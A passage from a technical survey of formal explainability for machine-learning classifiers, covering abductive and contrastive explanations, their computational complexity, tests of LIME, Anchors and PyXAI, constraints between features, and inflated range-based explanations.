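2. Ask the oracle for an input that agrees with v on h and has a different class. If there is none, return h.
3. Otherwise, add to the list the set of features on which this input differs from v.

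Every sufficient set must share a feature with every set on the list, because otherwise one of the inputs already found would be a counterexample to it. No sufficient set can therefore be smaller than h, so if h is sufficient, it is a smallest AXp. For the applicant with four yeses, the method might first try ∅, {Age} and {Purpose}. The counterexamples (0, 0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) rule these out, leaving {Credit} and {Bank} as the only one-feature candidates. Both are sufficient, so the method returns whichever it tries next.

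In the worst case, the number of rounds is exponential. The problem is to decide whether there is a small set such that all inputs matching it get the same class, and this combination of "there is" and "for all" is typical of Σ₂ᵖ. Even when the "for all" part can be tested in polynomial time, choosing the set can still be hard. For example, if a monotonic rule requires at least one yes from each of several groups of questions, the AXps of an applicant with only yeses are the minimal hitting sets of the groups. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard. Barceló, Monet and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding a smallest AXp is NP-hard even for decision trees. *ExplAIner* proves that a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver is enough for trees and d-DNNF circuits.

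The smaller explanations may not justify the extra computing time. In the 2019 experiments on neural networks, the method did not finish explaining all the inputs within 30 minutes on three of twelve datasets. On a hepatitis dataset with 19 features, the average explanation shrank from 11.4 features to 9.4, while the average time rose from 0.06 to 2.89 seconds. Ignatiev and colleagues call the advantage of smallest explanations "questionable".

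However, NP-hardness only describes the worst case. In *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, Fernandes and Rocha (2026) study linear models that abstain when the score falls between two thresholds. An explanation of an abstention must keep the score between them. Each freed feature uses up part of the margin to each threshold, so the features can no longer be ranked in a single order by how much margin they use. Fernandes and Rocha find smallest explanations with an integer program, which is NP-hard to solve in theory. On ten datasets, this was still faster than an earlier method based on linear programming, which runs in polynomial time and guarantees only subset-minimality.

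### Redundant features on decision-tree paths

The path from the root of a decision tree to a leaf can include tests that are unnecessary for explaining the prediction. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) therefore challenges a common reason for recommending decision trees for high-stakes decisions, which is that each prediction's path seems to explain it. In the bank's tree, an applicant with yes on Age and Credit and no on the other two features follows the path "Age yes, Purpose no, Credit yes". The only AXp is {Credit}. Age and Purpose are on the path because the tree tests them before Credit, but they had no bearing on this loan.

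Building a better decision tree doesn't always remove redundant features from its paths. Suppose a lender grants a loan if at least one of 20 answers is yes. For an applicant who answers no to all 20, any correct tree must test every answer, since an untested one could have been a yes. An applicant who differs only in the last answer tested also goes through 20 tests, but that single yes guarantees the loan. Every correct tree for this rule therefore has a path with 19 redundant features.

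The deletion algorithm removes redundant features from a decision tree path in polynomial time. We start with all the features on the path and try to drop each one, checking each time that the remaining features still rule out every leaf of the other classes.

A 2025 dispute concerned a different way of simplifying trees. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) note that many different trees can compute the same function. Such trees make the same prediction for every complete input, but they can rank the features differently and behave differently when a value is missing. McTavish and colleagues therefore translate each tree into a Boolean formula that doesn't depend on the order of the tests. They use the Quine–McCluskey method from circuit design, which lists the prime implicants of a function and selects a smallest collection of them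 that covers it.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, object that this method can take exponential time on some trees, while polynomial-time algorithms exist for the same tasks. For example, two trees compute different functions exactly when a leaf in one and a leaf with a different class in the other have compatible paths, so we can compare the trees by checking pairs of leaves.

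They also object that the comparison is correct only under certain conditions. One obvious danger is that a function can have several smallest formulas. For example, "x₁, x₂ and x₃ are not all equal" has two:

(x₁ ∧ ¬x₂) ∨ (x₂ ∧ ¬x₃) ∨ (x₃ ∧ ¬x₁)

(¬x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₂ ∧ x₃) ∨ (¬x₃ ∧ x₁)

A program that simplified two equivalent trees to different formulas and then compared the text would wrongly conclude that the trees differ.

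Marques-Silva and Ignatiev have the better argument when the goal is to explain a prediction. A smallest formula is hard to compute and can leave out explanations. For example, the tree that tests x₁ and then either x₂ or x₃ has the smallest formula (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₃). For the input (1, 1, 1), this formula gives the AXp {1, 2} but not {2, 3}, which the deletion algorithm finds if it tries removing x₁ first. The objection about running time matters less for trees small enough for people to read, and a single formula that represents all equivalent trees is useful for purposes other than explanation.

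### Scaling up to larger tree ensembles

Explaining tree ensembles is hard in the worst case, but exact methods can work well in practice. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* presents a method for finding conjunctive counterfactuals that computes an AXp as one of its steps. The whole procedure was efficient in the paper's experiments on XGBoost models.

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues call their SAT-based methods for explaining tree ensembles scalable and report that they are often faster than SMT solvers. Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*, write that SAT and MaxSAT methods "often fail to scale" as the trees become deeper and more numerous. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva co-wrote both papers, and the claims are compatible because a method can be faster than its rivals and still slow down badly as models grow. To address the problem, Hu and colleagues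 explain a simpler kind of model, ensembles of rules, which helps only people who can choose their model.

### Neural networks since 2019

Ignatiev and colleagues' first experiments, in 2019, used networks with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 units, on datasets with 9 to 32 features. With a MILP solver, computing one AXp took between 0.06 and 0.85 seconds on average, depending on the dataset. For networks with 15 or 20 hidden units that distinguish images of two handwritten digits, an AXp took 53 seconds on average and contained about 64% of the 784 pixels, or roughly 500. The SMT solvers didn't produce any explanation of an image within an hour.

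Marques-Silva, a co-author of that paper, wrote in 2026 that there had been "no observable improvements since then" for neural-network AXps that hold over the whole feature space. The best evidence against this claim is *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026), which explained networks with up to 64 hidden units, in four layers of 16, on five of the datasets from 2019.

Slicing cuts the range of a feature in half and handles each half separately, because some ReLU units become simpler on a smaller range. For example, suppose a unit computes −x₁ + 2x₂ before the ReLU, with x₁ between 0.2 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5. The result ranges from −0.3 to 0.8. On the upper half, where x₂ is at least 0.35, the result is never negative, so the solver no longer needs a yes/no variable for this unit. A set of features is sufficient if it passes the test on both halves, so slicing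 doesn't weaken the guarantee.

The table gives the total time in seconds to explain a fixed selection of test inputs from each dataset. Without slicing, the method is the same as in 2019.

| Dataset (features) | 2 hidden layers, no slicing | 3 hidden layers, no slicing | 4 hidden layers, no slicing | 4 hidden layers, three features sliced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto (25) | 13 | 56 | 387 | 460 |
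| Hepatitis (19) | 4 | 16 | 463 | 626 |
| Australian (14) | 32 | 150 | 6,156 | 3,867 |
| Heart-Statlog (13) | 10 | 70 | 3,318 | 1,974 |
| Glass (9) | 6 | 39 | 218 | 171 |

Slicing cut the time by up to 40% on the four-layer networks, but increased it on two of the five datasets. Depth had a far larger effect. Going from two hidden layers to four multiplied the time without slicing by 31 to 344. The Australian test set has at most about 70 inputs, so each explanation for the four-layer network took at least 88 seconds on average. In 2019, the average for a one-layer network on the same dataset was 0.33 seconds. Both groups used laptops with 8 GB of memory.

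Queiroz and colleagues explained networks with three times as many hidden units as those explained in 2019, so "no observable improvements" is a little too harsh. But the original method also finished on these larger networks, and a 40% saving is small when two more layers can make the task hundreds of times slower. Marques-Silva is right about the scale of the problem, since 64 hidden units is still tiny for a neural network. Many researchers have therefore turned to explanations that only have to hold within some distance of the instance.

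## Testing explainers against the definitions

The definition of a weak AXp applies to any set of features, however it was chosen, so an oracle can test the sets that Anchors, LIME or another logic-based tool returns. Suppose a heuristic explainer returns {Age} for the loan applicant with four yeses. We give a solver the conditions for a refusal (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂, ¬x₃ and ¬x₄) and the proposed explanation, x₁. Since x₁ is true, the first condition forces x₂ to be false, and the solver returns the input (1, 0, 0, 0). The bank refuses this applicant, who is over 20, so {Age} doesn't guarantee the loan.

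Testing whether a set of features is sufficient takes one oracle call. If the solver finds no counterexample, the set is sufficient, and one more call per feature shows whether any feature is redundant. {Age, Credit} is sufficient but not minimal, because Credit is sufficient without Age.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, built these checks into a tool called XPlainer, which also repairs sets that aren't sufficient. The repair uses the deletion algorithm but tries to drop the features outside the proposed set first, which is meant to keep most of the proposal. For {Age}, trying to drop Bank, Credit, Purpose and then Age gives {Age, Purpose}, but the order Purpose, Credit, Bank and then Age gives {Bank}, which keeps nothing of the proposal. Finding the AXp closest to the proposal is probably much harder, which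 is why they used a method that doesn't guarantee it.

### How LIME and Anchors did

In the same paper, Ignatiev and colleagues tested LIME and Anchors on five datasets about people: Adult (income), Lending and German (credit), and Recidivism and Compas (reoffending). For each dataset, they trained an XGBoost model with 50 trees of depth 3 per class and explained every distinct input. LIME's user must choose how many features it returns, so they used the size of an AXp that XPlainer had already found for the same input.

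| Dataset (features) | Inputs | LIME sets that aren't sufficient | Anchors sets that aren't sufficient | Average features, Anchors | Average features, AXp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending (9) | 4,414 | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Adult (12) | 5,579 | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Compas (11) | 778 | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Recidivism (15) | 3,696 | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| German (21) | 1,000 | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

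Most of the remaining sets were AXps, except on Recidivism, Compas and German, where many or most of LIME's sufficient sets had a redundant feature. Anchors' sufficient sets had a redundant feature for at most 1.7% of inputs on any dataset.

Anchors fails more often when the gap between the last two columns is larger. On Lending, one or two features usually guarantee the prediction, and Anchors usually finds them. On German, an AXp has nine features on average, but Anchors returns only about two. Length can't fully explain the failures, because LIME returned as many features as an AXp and still usually chose an insufficient set.

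Checking a set took 0.05 to 0.17 seconds on average for four of the datasets and 1.33 seconds for German, where repairing a set took another 8 seconds. These models are small, and the check becomes slow for the same models whose explanations are slow to compute.

One could test SHAP in the same way by taking its highest-scoring features, but Marques-Silva (2023) argues in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* that SHAP can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. He also writes that the sets from model-agnostic tools are insufficient "in the vast majority of cases". The 2019 figures support a weaker claim. Over all 15,467 inputs, about 64% of the Anchors sets and 61% of the LIME sets were insufficient, and the rate for Anchors ranged from 3% to almost 100%.

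Ignatiev and colleagues judge how easy explanations are to understand by their length. They describe AXps that use 15–50% of the features as "quite good in terms of interpretability". Length does not measure whether a loan officer who reads a nine-feature explanation can then predict the classifier's next decision. Testing that requires an experiment with people.

### A pit viper and a toad

One of the incorrect explanations is easy to check because the model is small. The model assigns animals to seven classes, using one tree per class, each with a single test, and predicts the class with the highest score. For a pit viper, the score for "reptile" is 0.0290 because the snake is venomous, and every other class scores below −0.05. Anchors explained the prediction by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins, without mentioning venom.

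The dataset also contains a toad, which matches the pit viper on all four features. The toad isn't venomous, so the reptile score falls to −0.0445. It has no tail, so the amphibian score rises to 0.0079, and the model classifies it as an amphibian.

XPlainer's repaired explanation is that the animal has no feathers, no milk, no fins, no legs, a backbone and a tail. The leaf values also show a second AXp, with "venomous" in place of "tail". Neither AXp can include hair or teeth, because none of the seven trees tests them. These two features, half of those Anchors selected, therefore have no effect on any of the model's predictions.

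Marques-Silva and Ignatiev illustrate this problem with a story about two friends, Bessie and Clive. A bank approves Bessie's loan and declines Clive's, and its AI gives both the same explanation, their age range and income range. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev write that researchers have observed similar situations with a frequency of up to 99.7%. That number matches the result for Anchors on German, which is the share of explanations with a counterexample somewhere in the feature space. The counterexample may be a combination of answers that no customer has given. Two real customers with the same explanation and opposite decisions, like the toad and the pit viper, would be stronger evidence against a tool, but the 99.7% doesn't measure how often that happens.

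### What Anchors is designed to guarantee

A defender of Anchors can reply that it was never meant to find sufficient sets. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an earlier paper by the same researchers, already defines the aim in terms of probability. The precision of a set of conditions is the expected share of inputs meeting them that get the same prediction, under a chosen distribution. The method looks for a short set whose precision is at least 1 − ε, where ε is the error the user accepts.

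Precision generally can't be computed exactly, as *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) points out, so Anchors estimates it from samples. In the version given in *MAnchors* (2025), a set therefore qualifies if its precision reaches the threshold with at least a given probability, and Anchors looks for the qualifying set with the largest coverage. Coverage is the set of possible inputs that match the explanation, and here its size also depends on the distribution.

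In the loan example, eight of the 16 inputs have yes for Age, and the bank refuses only one of those eight. If all eight are equally likely, {Age} has a precision of 87.5%, which is below a threshold of 95%. If instead only 3% of the bank's applicants over 20 borrow for something other than education and have neither good credit nor savings, {Age} has a precision of 97% and meets the threshold. The bank's rule and the counterexample that the solver finds are the same in both cases.

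With 30 yes/no features, fixing the values of three leaves about 134 million possible inputs. If these are all equally likely, a precision of 95% allows about 6.7 million of them to get a different class, whereas a solver rejects the set if it finds even one.

The 2019 figures are therefore strong evidence against reading an anchor as a rule without exceptions, although most people would read "if no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins, then reptile" that way. They are poor evidence about whether Anchors achieves its own aim, because a set with a single exception counts as a failure just like a set that is wrong half the time. Testing that aim requires measuring how many of the covered inputs get another class. Narodytska and colleagues did this in a separate 2019 paper, using an approximate model counter, a program that estimates how many assignments satisfy a formula.

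*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) treats sufficiency as a matter of degree and measures it for anchors by their average precision over the data. On this view, an AXp is the special case with no exceptions, and the tests above show only whether a set meets that condition.

### Bugs in a logic-based explainer

Logic-based tools claim to return sufficient sets, so an insufficient set is an error. In *PyXAI*, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues present a Python library that computes abductive and contrastive explanations for decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. They write that it derives explanations from the model itself, "ensuring them to be faithful". In 2025, Huang, Izza and colleagues checked the library's output in *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers*. They measured how often its abductive explanations were insufficient and how often they were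 sufficient but not minimal. They also checked whether its contrastive explanations were minimal.

PyXAI's developers reply in *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*. They admit one error, which made some explanations incorrect. In random forests with two classes, PyXAI applied the wrong tie-break rule when the same number of trees voted for each class.

For example, suppose a forest has four trees, each of which votes for class 1 if a different feature is 1, and the model predicts class 1 only if more than half the trees vote for it. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), an AXp needs three features. An explainer that counts a tie as a win for class 1 would accept just the first two, but the input (1, 1, 0, 0) has the same values for those features and gets class 0. The developers consider such cases infrequent and expect fewer of them in forests with more trees. They have fixed the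 bug, and PyXAI's *Release Notes* list the correction under version 1.1.1.

The study also found many explanations that weren't minimal, but the developers dispute this finding. Their tool looks for minimal sets of the conditions that the trees test, such as "age over 30", while Huang and colleagues looked for minimal sets of features. The developers give the example of a model that approves a medicine for patients over 5 who are either not over 30 or haven't had a certain vaccine. For an unvaccinated patient aged 25, the only AXp is {age}, because every 25-year-old is approved. PyXAI returns two explanations, "over 5 and not over 30" and "over 5 and unvaccinated". The second includes vaccination, so it fails the test for minimality even though neither of its conditions can be dropped.

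The developers are right that this isn't a bug, and they give a good reason for preferring conditions. A doctor who reads "age = 25" will see nothing wrong, but one who reads "over 5" can see that the model would give the medicine to six-year-olds. The disagreement is about which definition the tool should implement, and users comparing two tools need to know that "abductive explanation" may not mean the same thing in both.

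Some of the contrastive explanations in the study were wrong by any definition. The developers say these errors disappear when PyXAI accounts for the logical links between conditions, which they call a domain theory. For example, suppose three trees vote on whether age is over 5, whether it is at most 30, and whether the patient has a prescription. A 40-year-old with a prescription gets two yes votes out of three. A solver that treats the conditions as independent can turn off "over 5" alone, which leaves one yes vote, and report that a lower age would change the prediction. But anyone aged 5 or under is also at most 30, so the second tree would switch to yes and the prediction would stay the same.

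This answer is less satisfying than the one about minimality, because some users will run the tool without the domain theory if they can, and the result will look as rigorous as a correct explanation.

The developers add that no one can soundly evaluate an algorithm against the wrong specification. The same objection applies to the strongest reading of the 2019 results against Anchors, and Ignatiev and Marques-Silva worked on both studies. The tie-break error is still a fault, because it made explanations incorrect under PyXAI's own definition.

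### Certified explainers

Marques-Silva concludes that the guarantees of logic-based explanations matter only if someone can check the programs that compute them. Some of that checking doesn't require trusting a solver. For example, to show that the AXp {Age, Purpose} is minimal for the applicant with four yeses, an explainer can supply the inputs (0, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0), and anyone can run the bank's classifier to confirm that it refuses both. No short list of inputs can show that {Age, Purpose} is sufficient, because sufficiency is a claim about every input that shares the applicant's values for those two features.

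For a contrastive explanation, unlike an abductive one, running the classifier on a single witness is enough to confirm that changing the chosen features can alter the prediction. Showing minimality requires a proof that no smaller change works.

There are two ways to certify the part that we can't check by running the classifier. The solver can write out a proof each time it reports that no counterexample exists, and a much simpler program can check that proof. SAT solvers have done this for years. The other way is to prove once that the explainer's algorithm is correct for every input. Hurault and Marques-Silva did this in 2023 for monotonic classifiers with a proof assistant, which is a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof.

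Monotonic classifiers are a natural place to start because the algorithm is short and doesn't need a solver. In the version in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), each test runs the classifier only twice, once with the free features at their lowest values and once with them at their highest.

The certificate covers only classifiers that really are monotonic. The bank's rule is monotonic because changing a feature from no to yes never turns an approval into a refusal. In 2024, Marques-Silva listed certifying other explainers as future work, so the certificate did not yet cover the tree ensembles on which PyXAI's bugs appeared.

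### When the formula differs from the deployed model

A correct proof covers only the formula that the solver received. If that formula and the program that a bank runs disagree on some inputs, a set of features can be sufficient for one and not for the other. Checking the proof won't reveal the mismatch, because the proof doesn't involve the program.

It is easy to encode the wrong classifier when the model is a random forest. Textbooks often describe random forests as taking a majority vote, but scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, averages the class probabilities from the trees. If three trees give class 1 probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, a majority vote picks class 1, but the average is about 0.43, so scikit-learn picks class 0.

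The mismatch can also appear in a tool that used to work correctly. PyXAI's *Release Notes* list a fix for prediction errors that began when XGBoost changed how it handles base_score, the starting value it adds to every score. They also list a fix for discrete feature values in LightGBM, another library for boosted trees.

A mismatch caused by rounding is harder to notice. The 2019 encoding of boosted trees by Ignatiev and colleagues uses exact arithmetic, while ordinary programs use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. Suppose three trees contribute 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3, and the class is 1 if the total is above zero. The exact total is zero, so the class is 0. Standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding in that order, gives about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the class is 1. Rounding the leaf values in the formula, as the work on lateral spreading did for XGBoost, removes one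 source of disagreement, but the deployed program also rounds after each addition, which exact sums don't reproduce.

Rounding only matters when two scores are almost equal, so it's very unlikely to account for failure rates of 80% or more in the 2019 tests. It matters more for AXps, since they often cover inputs close to the decision boundary. An explainer can allow for rounding by requiring the predicted class's score to exceed every other score by more than the largest rounding error the program could make. This is the same kind of condition as the minimum score τ in the confidence-aware explanations of Chagas and colleagues, with a much smaller τ.

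Running the deployed model catches some of these errors. If a solver returns a counterexample and the model gives it the original class, the formula must be wrong. But when the solver reports that there is no counterexample, there is no input to test the model on. Comparing the formula and the model on a large sample of inputs may still expose a mistake, but it can't prove that they agree everywhere.

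## Constraints between features and ranges of values

An AXp has to guarantee the prediction even for inputs that can't exist, such as a pregnant man. In the loan example, suppose that everyone with more than 50,000 in the bank also has a credit score above 700. This constraint, Bank → Credit, rules out the four inputs with yes on Bank and no on Credit, leaving 12 of the 16.

### Impossible inputs make explanations longer

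Without the constraint, the refused applicant with yes only on Age has one AXp, {Purpose, Credit, Bank}. Bank is included because of inputs like (1, 0, 0, 1), an applicant with savings and poor credit. The constraint rules out such applicants, so {Purpose, Credit} is then enough to explain the refusal.

In *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, Gorji and Rubin therefore quantify only over permitted inputs. If C(x) means that x satisfies all the constraints, and v itself satisfies them, a set X is sufficient when

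∀x ∈ F: (C(x) ∧ x_X = v_X) → κ(x) = κ(v)

Any set that passes the original test also passes the constrained test, because the constraints leave fewer inputs to check. Every ordinary AXp therefore contains an AXp under the constraints, so the shortest explanation never gets longer.

Adding constraints can still increase the number of explanations. Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree to recognise which final positions in tic-tac-toe are wins for X. One winning position had 8 explanations without constraints, 11 when they ruled out squares containing both symbols, and 46 when they also required the players to take turns.

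Existing tools need little modification. A solver that searches for counterexamples can take C(x) as an extra condition, which is equivalent to giving every impossible input the same class as the instance. Giving impossible inputs the opposite class lengthens explanations. For example, the refused applicant's explanation would include Bank again.

The witness for a contrastive explanation (CXp) must also satisfy the constraint. Without the constraint, the refused applicant has the CXps {Purpose}, {Credit} and {Bank}. The only witness for {Bank} is the input (1, 0, 0, 1), which the constraint rules out, so only {Purpose} and {Credit} remain. Their only minimal hitting set is {Purpose, Credit}, which by the hitting-set theorem is the only abductive explanation under the constraint.

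### Redundant explanations and coverage

Under this definition, the applicant with four yeses has the same AXps with the constraint as without it: {Age, Purpose}, {Credit} and {Bank}. But the constraint makes {Bank} redundant. Its coverage, the set of permitted inputs that match it, consists of four inputs, all with good credit. {Credit} covers those four and four more.

Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that constraints can also lead to explanations made up of features the classifier does not use. Suppose the bank's rule used only credit scores. For an applicant with good credit and savings, {Bank} would be an AXp under the constraint, even though the rule does not use the bank balance.

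These superfluous explanations can be very numerous. Suppose a student's record lists ten exams and an overall result, which is "pass" exactly when the student has passed at least five exams. A classifier reads only the overall result. For a student who passed every exam, each of the 252 sets of five exams is an AXp under the constraint, and so is {overall result}.

Cooper and Amgoud remove such explanations by comparing coverage. A sufficient set is a coverage-based explanation if no other sufficient set covers all the same permitted inputs and at least one more. This leaves only {overall result} for the student. For the loan applicant, it leaves {Credit} and {Age, Purpose}. {Age, Purpose} stays because it covers (1, 1, 0, 0), which {Credit} doesn't.

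Two more types deal with explanations that cover exactly the same inputs. Suppose the constraint also holds in reverse, so that Credit and Bank always have the same answer.

| Type | Which sets qualify | Applicant with four yeses, if Credit and Bank always agree |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage-based | sufficient sets that no other sufficient set beats on coverage | {Age, Purpose}, {Credit}, {Bank}, {Credit, Bank} |
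| Minimal coverage-based | the subset-minimal ones among these | {Age, Purpose}, {Credit}, {Bank} |
| Preferred coverage-based | one minimal set from each group with equal coverage | {Age, Purpose}, and either {Credit} or {Bank} |

Without constraints, the minimal coverage-based explanations are simply the AXps.

Comparing coverage makes the problem harder, because the test must rule out every rival set. Testing whether a sufficient set is coverage-based is Π₂ᵖ-complete, where Π₂ᵖ is Σ₂ᵖ with the "yes" and "no" answers swapped. To find a coverage-based explanation, Cooper and Amgoud start from any sufficient set and repeatedly replace it with a rival that covers strictly more, until no such rival exists. This takes at most one test per feature, and making the result minimal adds only two SAT solver calls per feature. Finding an explanation of any of the three types is therefore in FP^Σ₂ᵖ,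 while finding an AXp is in FP^NP.

If an instance has few AXps under the constraints, a simpler method is to list them all and discard each one whose coverage lies strictly inside another's, using ordinary solver calls to compare coverages. This finds every minimal coverage-based explanation, but it fails in cases like the exam record, where the list is too long.

The most general explanation may not be the shortest. In another of Gorji and Rubin's tests, a decision tree predicts how patients recover from head injuries. Seven yes/no features encode the patient's age band, with the constraint that exactly one is yes. For a patient in band 1, one explanation is "band 1" together with two clinical findings. Another is "not band 6, not band 7" with the same two findings. The first has fewer conditions, but the second also covers patients in bands 2 to 5. Gorji and Rubin return both, whereas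 Cooper and Amgoud's definition keeps only the second. Cooper and Amgoud's definition is better for someone who wants to know how the model treats other patients, though its explanations can be longer.

### Learning constraints from data

Some constraints are true by definition, such as "a patient is in exactly one age band". Others usually have to be found, because few datasets list them. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) extracts them from the training data. The method discards the class column, treats each feature in turn as the class, and uses a MaxSAT solver to list short if-then rules that every row obeys. In a dataset about incomes, one such rule is "if Relationship is Husband, then Status is Married".

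They ran the method on 62 versions of 24 datasets. With at most five conditions per rule, it found an average of about 1,960 rules per dataset. The table shows how the rules affected the smallest explanations of boosted-tree models.

| Dataset | Features in AXp, no rules | Features in AXp, with rules | Features in CXp, no rules | Features in CXp, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
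| Compas | 3.91 | 3.09 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Lending | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| Recidivism | 6.04 | 4.04 | 1.17 | 1.67 |

The CXps grow because many one-feature changes lead to inputs that the rules forbid. Yu and colleagues prove that every CXp under constraints contains an ordinary one. For boosted trees, the constraints raised computation time from 80 to 82 milliseconds for AXps and from 97 to 151 milliseconds for CXps.

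Heuristic explainers also seem to do better when the rules are taken into account. For boosted trees, the share of correct explanations, averaged over the datasets, rose from 14% to 73% for Anchors, from 73% to 94% for SHAP and from 38% to 61% for LIME. So much of the failure rate in tests over the whole feature space comes from counterexamples that never occur in the data. This supports the suspicion that the 2019 figures for Anchors have little bearing on real customers.

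However, the rules may also exclude real customers. On held-out data, the average rule was correct for about 99% of rows. If a dataset has 2,000 rules and each fails for 1% of new rows, a new row still breaks 20 rules on average. The failures may be concentrated in a few unusual rows, but the guarantee no longer covers the people in those rows.

### When a learned constraint is false

The solver proves only that the prediction holds for inputs that satisfy every constraint. If a constraint is false, some real inputs violate it, so the proof does not cover them and the explanation may be wrong for them.

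In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a model predicts a high income for anyone who is married. Among the rest, it predicts a low income for men who aren't husbands and a high income for everyone else. For a separated man whose relationship is "not in family", the ordinary abductive explanation is {Status, Relationship, Sex}. Given a rule from the data that men who are not in a family are separated, {Relationship, Sex} is sufficient.

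The rule is false outside a small sample. A man who has never married and isn't in a family breaks it, but the model also predicts a low income for him, so the explanation is still correct for him. A married man who lives apart from his family breaks it too, but the model predicts a high income for him, so he is a counterexample that the solver never checked.

Yu and colleagues address this by listing the rules on which an explanation depends. They first test the explanation without any rules. If it fails, they try removing the rules one at a time and keep only those that the proof needs. In this example, the list would contain the rule about separated men. A user who rejects that rule can ask for a new explanation without it.

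With coverage-based explanations, a false constraint can instead hide a correct and useful explanation. Suppose some applicants do have savings and poor credit. {Bank} then covers people whom {Credit} doesn't, so it shouldn't be discarded. The list of rules used in a proof wouldn't show this error, because {Credit} is sufficient without any rules.

Constraints that hold by definition avoid these problems, so there is little reason not to use them. When mined rules shorten an explanation, they also weaken its guarantee, so the user should see the rules as well as the explanation.

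### Replacing values with ranges

In the head-injury example, the condition "not band 6, not band 7" is a range of ages. An AXp can express this range only because the encoding splits age into yes/no features.

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, start from an AXp X and replace each condition xⱼ = vⱼ with xⱼ ∈ Eⱼ, where Eⱼ is a set of values that contains vⱼ. The sets have to satisfy

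∀x ∈ F: (xⱼ ∈ Eⱼ for every j in X) → κ(x) = κ(v)

and we can't add any further values to one of them without losing the guarantee. The result is an inflated explanation. In the loan example, "the bank balance is 60,000" becomes "the bank balance is above 50,000", which is the condition in the bank's own rule.

Their main example is a classifier for student grades, with all marks out of 10. The score is 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework, or the mark for an optional project if that is higher. A score of 9 or more gets an A, and a score from 7 up to 9 gets a B. A student with 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project has a score of 8 and gets a B. One AXp is {quiz, project}. To widen the quiz mark, we hold the project mark at 8, let the other two marks vary, and proceed as follows:

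1. Try the highest quiz mark, 10. The score could then reach 3 + 6 + 1 = 10, which is an A, so the range can't extend that far.
2. Raise the quiz mark from 5 in steps of 0.2. At 6.6 the score is at most 8.98, still a B. At 6.8 it could be 9.04, so the range stops at 6.6.
3. Try the lowest quiz mark, 0. The project mark of 8 still secures a B, so the range extends down to 0.

The same procedure widens the range for the project mark, so the explanation becomes "the quiz mark is at most 6.6 and the project mark is between 7 and 8.8". Contrastive explanations can have ranges too. For this student, {project} is a CXp, and adding the range "9 or more" gives the direction of the change, which a plain CXp leaves out.

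The true upper limit for the quiz mark is just below 6⅔. Smaller steps get closer to it but need more solver calls. With a step of 2, the algorithm would try 7, fail, and leave the upper limit at 5. For tree ensembles, the algorithm can find the exact limits by adding one interval at a time, because the trees treat all values between two neighbouring thresholds alike.

Izza and colleagues tested inflation on random forests of 100 trees for 38 datasets. Finding an AXp took 0.4 seconds on average across the datasets, and finding an inflated explanation took 7.1 seconds. One breast-cancer dataset took 144 seconds per explanation and accounts for more than half of the 7.1-second average, so inflated explanations usually take less time.

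The gain from inflation is harder to judge. The number of values or intervals it adds ranges from none to an average of 832 per explanation, depending on the dataset. A forest with more thresholds has more intervals to add, so these counts don't measure how many more inputs an explanation covers. Inflation can't add a value to a yes/no feature in an AXp, because allowing both values would free the feature completely.

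### The order of widening and the most general ranges

Widening the range of one feature can limit how far another can be widened. In an example from Kolárik and colleagues, a small network has three inputs between 0 and 4. For the input (1, 1, 3), with the AXp {x₁, x₃}, the prediction holds for every x₂ exactly when 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 16. If we widen x₁ first, it can fall to 1/6, and x₃ then can't fall below 3. If we widen x₃ first, it can fall to 2 while x₁ stays at 1 or above. The second order covers a volume of the feature space over 50% larger than the first.

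| Explanation of (1, 1, 3) | Conditions | Volume covered, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| AXp | x₁ = 1, x₃ = 3 | 0 |
| Inflated, x₁ first | x₁ ≥ 1/6, x₃ ≥ 3 | 15.3 |
| Inflated, x₃ first | x₁ ≥ 1, x₃ ≥ 2 | 24 |
| Largest possible ranges | x₁ ≥ 1, x₂ ≤ 3.25, x₃ ≥ 1.4 | 25.4 |
| One space explanation | x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 | 32 |

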